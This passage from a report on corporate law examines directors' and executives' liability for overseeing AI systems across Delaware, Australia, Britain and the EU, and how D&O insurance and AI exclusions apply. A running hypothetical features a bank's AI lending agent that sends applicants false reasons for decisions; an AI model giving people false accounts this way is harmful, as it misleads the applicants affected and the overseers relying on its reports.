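The requirement to first demand that the board sue is an obstacle to shareholders who want to sue the bank's compliance chief on its behalf. If managers hide the false letters well, the directors haven't done anything wrong, so they can decide impartially whether the bank should sue. Shareholders then normally have to leave the decision to them. An officer who thoroughly deceives the board may therefore be safer from shareholder suits than one who involves it, though the board could still sue or fire the officer if it found out. A bankruptcy trustee or a new owner could also bring the claim later without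 asking the old board.

The eXp case overcame this obstacle because the directors had allegedly ignored the warnings too. eXp's chief executive, Glenn Sanford, allegedly covered up the assaults, kept information from the board, retaliated against the director who reported it and profited from keeping the two agents at the company. McCormick wrote that "the active misconduct here is the cover-up and retaliation", so the claim didn't depend on whether the assaults breached a duty to the company. An executive who learned that the lending agent was breaking the law and hid this from directors to protect a bonus would face a similar claim. In 2025, another judge of the same court had taken a narrower view of workplace misconduct, and the state's supreme court hasn't settled the disagreement.

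### What written reports can prove

The same board papers can help directors win an oversight case or cause them to lose it. After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to assign clear responsibility for each mission-critical risk, maintain a working process for raising and fixing problems, and record their discussions at the time. Such records showed that Boeing's directors had tried to exercise oversight.

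But records also prove what directors knew. The draft lawsuit from Regions's former general counsel helped the bank's shareholders because it showed what the directors had been told and when. A report that gives an AI agent's error rate does the same, and the number is harder to explain away than a vague worry about quality. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to work out why an AI system behaved as it did, which makes it harder for a company to show afterwards that it had fixed the problem.

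Detailed records don't help directors much if other evidence contradicts them. In 2026 a Delaware judge temporarily blocked a plan to keep the founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, in control. A committee of directors had met 18 times and produced hundreds of pages of detailed minutes and presentations, but its members had also used self-deleting Signal messages after being warned that a lawsuit was likely. The judge found a reasonable probability that the committee hadn't acted in good faith, according to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*. The case concerned a conflict of interest, which is judged under different rules from oversight claims. On 3 November the court sent the supreme court questions about how to judge directors' good faith, including whether to do so one director at a time (Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026)). The answers could affect oversight claims, which also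 depend on good faith.

Suppose the minutes of the bank's audit committee for March read: "Monitoring caught 20 of 100 known violations. The committee asked for a repair and a new test by June." If the June minutes record that the software caught 92 of 100 in the new test, the directors have an excellent defence. If the June minutes don't mention the test, the March entry proves that the directors knew about the problem, and a judge may infer that they did nothing. A vaguer entry, such as "The committee received the report on the lending agent", would give shareholders less to quote, but it would be almost no evidence that the directors had read the report.

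## Directors' liability outside Delaware, and insurance

Delaware is unusual in requiring bad faith before directors are liable for poor oversight. In Australia, Britain and much of the European Union, directors who oversee an automated system carelessly can be personally liable even if they acted honestly. Courts developed these rules in cases about casinos, banks and financial advisers, so how they apply to AI is still partly uncertain.

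| | Is carelessness enough? | Who usually acts | What a director may face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Rarely, because most large companies excuse directors from damages for it | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Damages |
| Australia | Yes | The regulator, ASIC | A penalty and a ban from managing companies |
| United Kingdom | Yes | The company or its liquidator; regulators at financial firms | Damages; at financial firms, also a fine or a ban |
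| European Union | Often, under national company law | The company; regulators in some industries | Damages, and penalties in some industries |

### The Australian duty of care

Section 180(1) of Australia's *Corporations Act* requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in their position. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the chief justice of New South Wales, applies this duty to AI, though it doesn't bind any court. Bell explains that directors may rely on what managers tell them without checking it, unless the directors knew, or with ordinary care should have known, of facts that make this unreasonable. The "should have known" test is the main difference from Delaware, where shareholders have to show that directors knew they were failing in their duty.

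ASIC can also sue directors itself. It doesn't need a shareholder willing to sue, and it doesn't have to ask the board first.

It sometimes uses the company's own breach of the law to show that a director was careless, an approach that lawyers call stepping-stone liability. Piper Alderman's *Stepping stone claims* finds the fullest statement of it in a 2016 ruling on Storm Financial, a financial advice company. ASIC argued the case in two steps:

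1. Storm Financial had broken the *Corporations Act* by giving clients inappropriate advice.
2. Its directors, Mr and Mrs Cassimatis, had breached their own duty of care by using their powers in a way that caused or permitted this.

If the bank's lending agent sent false reasons to Australian applicants, it would probably be easy to take the first step and show that the bank is liable. Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026) write in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* that Australian organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even without a human instruction. ASIC would then have to show that a careful director would have foreseen the false letters and acted on that risk, for example by ordering a test.

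On appeal, most of the judges agreed that ASIC didn't have to prove the company had lost money, according to Mallesons' *Storm Financial*. Harm to the company's reputation counts too, so the bank's directors couldn't defend themselves by showing that the false letters were profitable. Justice Rares dissented and questioned ASIC's use of this approach to seek penalties against directors when companies break the law. His concern is reasonable, because a regulator that has proved the company's breach may treat proof of the director's carelessness as a formality.

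The test would change the result for some of the bank's directors. If their audit committee received a yearly report on lending law that never mentioned the agent, a Delaware claim would probably fail because the directors had a reporting system. An Australian judge could ask whether a careful director would have noticed the omission. But if every report falsely showed compliance and nothing looked wrong, the directors would probably not be liable in Australia either.

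Australia's business judgment rule wouldn't help the directors much. It protects a decision that a director consciously made, but not continuing supervision, according to Mondaq's *Governance Accountability After ASIC v Bekier & Ors*. The directors could use the rule to defend introducing the agent, but not failing to check on it afterwards.

Bell also concludes that a board can't delegate its powers to an AI system, because the statute allows delegation to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI system isn't a person. This rarely affects decisions about loans or refunds, because the board delegates to managers, who then use the software. The board is responsible for what those managers do unless it reasonably believed they were reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether managers must now also be competent in using AI.

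### What Star's directors were told

ASIC's Star Entertainment case tested whether directors are liable for risks that managers failed to report, though it involved no autonomous system. In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 current and former directors and officers of the casino company over their handling of money-laundering risks. The case centred on junkets, which are businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino.

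Mondaq's *The Star Decision* describes what the seven non-executive directors, who had no management jobs at the company, received:

- In November 2017 and February 2018, managers asked them to approve higher credit limits for two junket operators, without holding a meeting.
- The board papers for December 2017 ran to 235 pages. An appendix noted that one of the operators had reportedly been detained in China in 2012 over alleged money laundering, but the paper it belonged to didn't mention this.
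- In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG reported weaknesses in how Star vetted junkets. The directors got a summary that left out the weaknesses and said that managers had agreed to act on every recommendation.
- In 2019 a long paper briefly mentioned compliance "concerns" about a room for high-spending gamblers. Other documents left out critical facts or were wrong.

The directors also had reasons to feel reassured. An independent report in 2016 had found Star's controls adequate, and the government's financial-crime agency had reviewed its casinos favourably in 2017.

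On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court cleared all seven directors. He thought ASIC's case was affected by hindsight, because a reasonable director would have assumed that managers were dealing with the risks and would report any serious problem. ASIC had also made its case harder to prove by arguing both that executives had kept information from the board and that the board should have acted anyway. The Law Society Journal nevertheless describes the directors' escape as narrow, because the judge criticised them for not asking enough questions.

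He found that Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, and Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had breached their duty. Both had information they should have passed to the board. The judge treated Bekier as knowing the contents of emails that colleagues had forwarded with only the note "FYI" (Mondaq's *ASIC v Bekier*). An executive who leaves automated alerts about a lending agent unread could presumably face the same finding. Bekier also couldn't use the business judgment rule, because he hadn't shown that he had considered whether to tell the board (Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors*).

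In June the court ordered Bekier to pay a penalty of A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven years (ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, 2026). Two other executives had admitted breaches and accepted smaller penalties in 2025. Bekier and Martin appealed in July, and in August Martin won a delay in paying until the court decides her appeal (Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*).

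Star itself was later fined A$260 million for breaking money-laundering law, which left it close to administration, a form of insolvency (Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches*).

An accountability gap protected Star's non-executive directors, as it often would in Delaware, but not the executives who had failed to inform them. Delaware shareholders might have struggled to sue those executives if the board was innocent, whereas ASIC could sue them whether or not the board was at fault.

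### Long board papers and AI summaries

Star's directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting, especially when important papers arrived only minutes beforehand. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee was unimpressed, because a board can control what managers send it. He compared modern board papers to "an electronic publishing project", according to *AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). He suggested that managers include everything partly to protect themselves from criticism.

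Lee also discussed directors who use AI to get through their board papers. He accepted that it could help with the volume, but said that boards should adopt a formal policy on its use and that directors must still read the papers themselves. Since nobody at Star had used AI this way, later courts needn't follow these remarks.

They are still sensible advice. If a director had asked an AI tool to cut Star's 235 pages to two, the tool might well have left out the reported detention, as the managers' own paper did. Asking for every mention of an arrest, detention or investigation would have been more likely to find it. A director who relied on the summary might also lose a legal protection. Australian law presumes that directors acted reasonably if they relied on information from an employee, adviser, fellow director or committee and assessed it independently. Bell doubts that this presumption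 reliably covers the output of an AI system.

He suggests that managers tell the board when they have used AI to prepare a paper, how they used it and what they checked. Such disclosure would have helped anyone reading an AI agent's account of its own work.

### Named managers in British finance

Section 174 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Each director must at least meet the standard expected of anyone doing the same job, and a director with special expertise must meet a higher one. A former software engineer on the bank's board might therefore have to notice a weakness in the lending agent that her colleagues could miss without breaching their duty.

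Unlike Delaware companies, British companies can't excuse their directors in advance from liability for negligence. But directors owe their duty of care to the company, so normally the company itself has to sue them, and shareholders need a court's permission to sue on its behalf. For most directors, the risk of being sued becomes serious only if the company fails or new owners take over.

Financial firms have a stricter system, the Senior Managers regime. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in the job. They don't have to prove that the manager knew about the breach.

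Regulators have already used the regime over a failed computer system. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready to run the system. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's assurances too easily could face a similar complaint.

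The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has refused to write special rules for AI. Its chief executive said in December 2025 that it would step in only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with" (Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services*, 2025). In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA and the Bank of England for a "wait and see" approach (BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*). It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could cause harm (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*).

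The FCA published its answer on 19 October. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, with expert help where necessary. Human oversight should be meaningful, not a formality. A firm should also be able to say who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it (Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026)).

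Naming one accountable person is especially useful for AI agents, because a bank's heads of lending, technology and compliance could each believe that its agent was someone else's responsibility. The FCA also wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Reporting would give those managers less excuse for not knowing about problems.

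The guidance is less helpful on how much checking is enough. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it contains 20 short case studies, which the FCA calls illustrative. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a minimum sample size or an acceptable error rate. A manager who has tested 300 of a million loan decisions still can't be sure that testing 300 was reasonable.

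### The European Union

The EU's *AI Act* puts its duties on companies, not directors. A bank that uses AI to judge whether people can repay loans will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If it fails to do this, the bank pays the fine. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

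Two other EU laws give duties to a company's management body, meaning its board or the people who direct it:

- The *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It makes the management body ultimately responsible for risks from the firm's computer systems, and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date. Authorities can penalise individual members where national law makes them responsible.
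- NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers industries such as energy, transport and health care. Management bodies must approve and oversee security measures, and countries must make it possible to hold them liable. The deadline for national laws was 17 October 2024, but many countries missed it. Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

Both laws are mainly about security and reliability. They could apply if outsiders took control of the bank's lending agent or if it stopped working, but they are poorly suited to an agent that runs normally and gives applicants false reasons.

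Outside Delaware, a director's liability for failing to oversee an AI system properly would depend mostly on national company law. German managers, for example, can owe their company damages for ordinary carelessness. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance chief of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because its system for preventing bribery had been inadequate, though he later settled for much less. A Delaware court would instead have asked whether he had acted in bad faith.

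### Who pays

Directors rarely pay large settlements themselves. Companies often promise to indemnify them, covering their legal costs and some of what they owe, but the law limits this. A Delaware company can usually pay a settlement with outsiders if the director acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it can pay legal costs but not the settlement, because that money is owed to the company itself.

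Penalties are harder to pass on to a company or insurer. Australian law forbids Star from paying Bekier's penalty. British financial firms can't pay a manager's FCA fine or insure against it.

D and O insurance, short for directors' and officers' insurance, fills some of these gaps. A typical policy for a listed company has three parts:

| Part | Whom it pays for | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | Directors and officers | The company can't or won't indemnify them |
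| Side B | The company | It has indemnified them |
| Side C | The company | Investors sue the company itself over its shares or other securities |

These policies exclude fraud, deliberate dishonesty and wilful lawbreaking. The exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment that nobody can appeal, and until then the insurer keeps paying for the defence. Without the need for a final judgment, an insurer could stop paying as soon as somebody accused a director of dishonesty. The wording varies, and some policies require the finding to come from the original lawsuit, not from a later one that the insurer brings.

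When a German stock corporation buys liability insurance for its executives, the law requires them to pay at least 10% of any loss themselves, up to a limit of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary.

### A settlement before any finding

In the earlier example, a Delaware bank's directors ignored an audit showing that its monitoring missed false letters. Suppose the bank has a $50 million policy with all three parts and a separate $20 million policy with only Side A cover. Under the larger policy, the bank bears the first $5 million of any costs it covers for directors. Shareholders bring a derivative suit, and the judge lets it go forward.

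1. The directors' lawyers cost $12 million. The bank pays them and recovers $7 million from the main policy, which leaves $43 million of cover.
2. The two sides settle for $50 million. The bank can't pay this, so the main policy pays its remaining $43 million and the Side A policy pays $7 million.
3. The shareholders' lawyers receive $10 million of the settlement and the bank keeps $40 million. After its own $5 million share of the legal costs, it is $35 million better off.

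The directors pay nothing, and nobody has decided whether they acted in bad faith.

Now suppose the directors go to trial instead, the judge finds bad faith and awards $80 million, and their appeal fails. The insurers could argue that the exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing now applies. They might lose that argument, because consciously neglecting a duty doesn't always count as dishonesty or wilful lawbreaking under a policy's wording. If the insurers won, the directors would have to pay the whole $80 million themselves.

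The shareholders' lawyers also have reason to avoid this, since nine directors may not have $80 million between them. Both sides are therefore better off settling while insurance coverage is certain. This helps explain why courts rarely decide whether directors acted in bad faith, and why the Boeing and Meta cases ended without a finding.

### Policies that exclude AI

Some insurers now offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted the broadest well-known exclusion for directors. It is written for D and O, professional liability, and fiduciary liability policies (the last cover people who run employee benefit plans). It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, by anyone. This specifically includes claims about inadequate company policies or training on AI, and about the company's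 statements on AI. The exclusion would apply to a claim like the one against the bank's directors, and to one like Zillow's if the pricing software counted as AI.

Other exclusions matter less to directors. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced several exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover harms such as injuries, damaged property and defamation. If a company's chatbot defamed a customer, the company might have to pay the damages itself, but its D&O policy would be unaffected.

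Insurers choose whether to add any of these exclusions to a policy, and there seems to be no public count of how many have, so the existence of the exclusions doesn't show that most directors have lost cover. What an exclusion covers also depends on how the policy defines AI. If the policy defines it as software that infers its outputs from data, the exclusion may not apply to a fixed list of billing codes like the one Cigna describes, even if the list is used to deny thousands of claims.

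If both of the bank's policies had Berkley's exclusion, the bank could still pay its directors' lawyers, but neither the bank nor the insurers would pay the $50 million settlement. The shareholders' lawyers would probably accept whatever the directors could afford. A $6 million settlement, for example, would be only half of the $12 million the bank had spent defending the directors, and the shareholders' lawyers would take their share from it.
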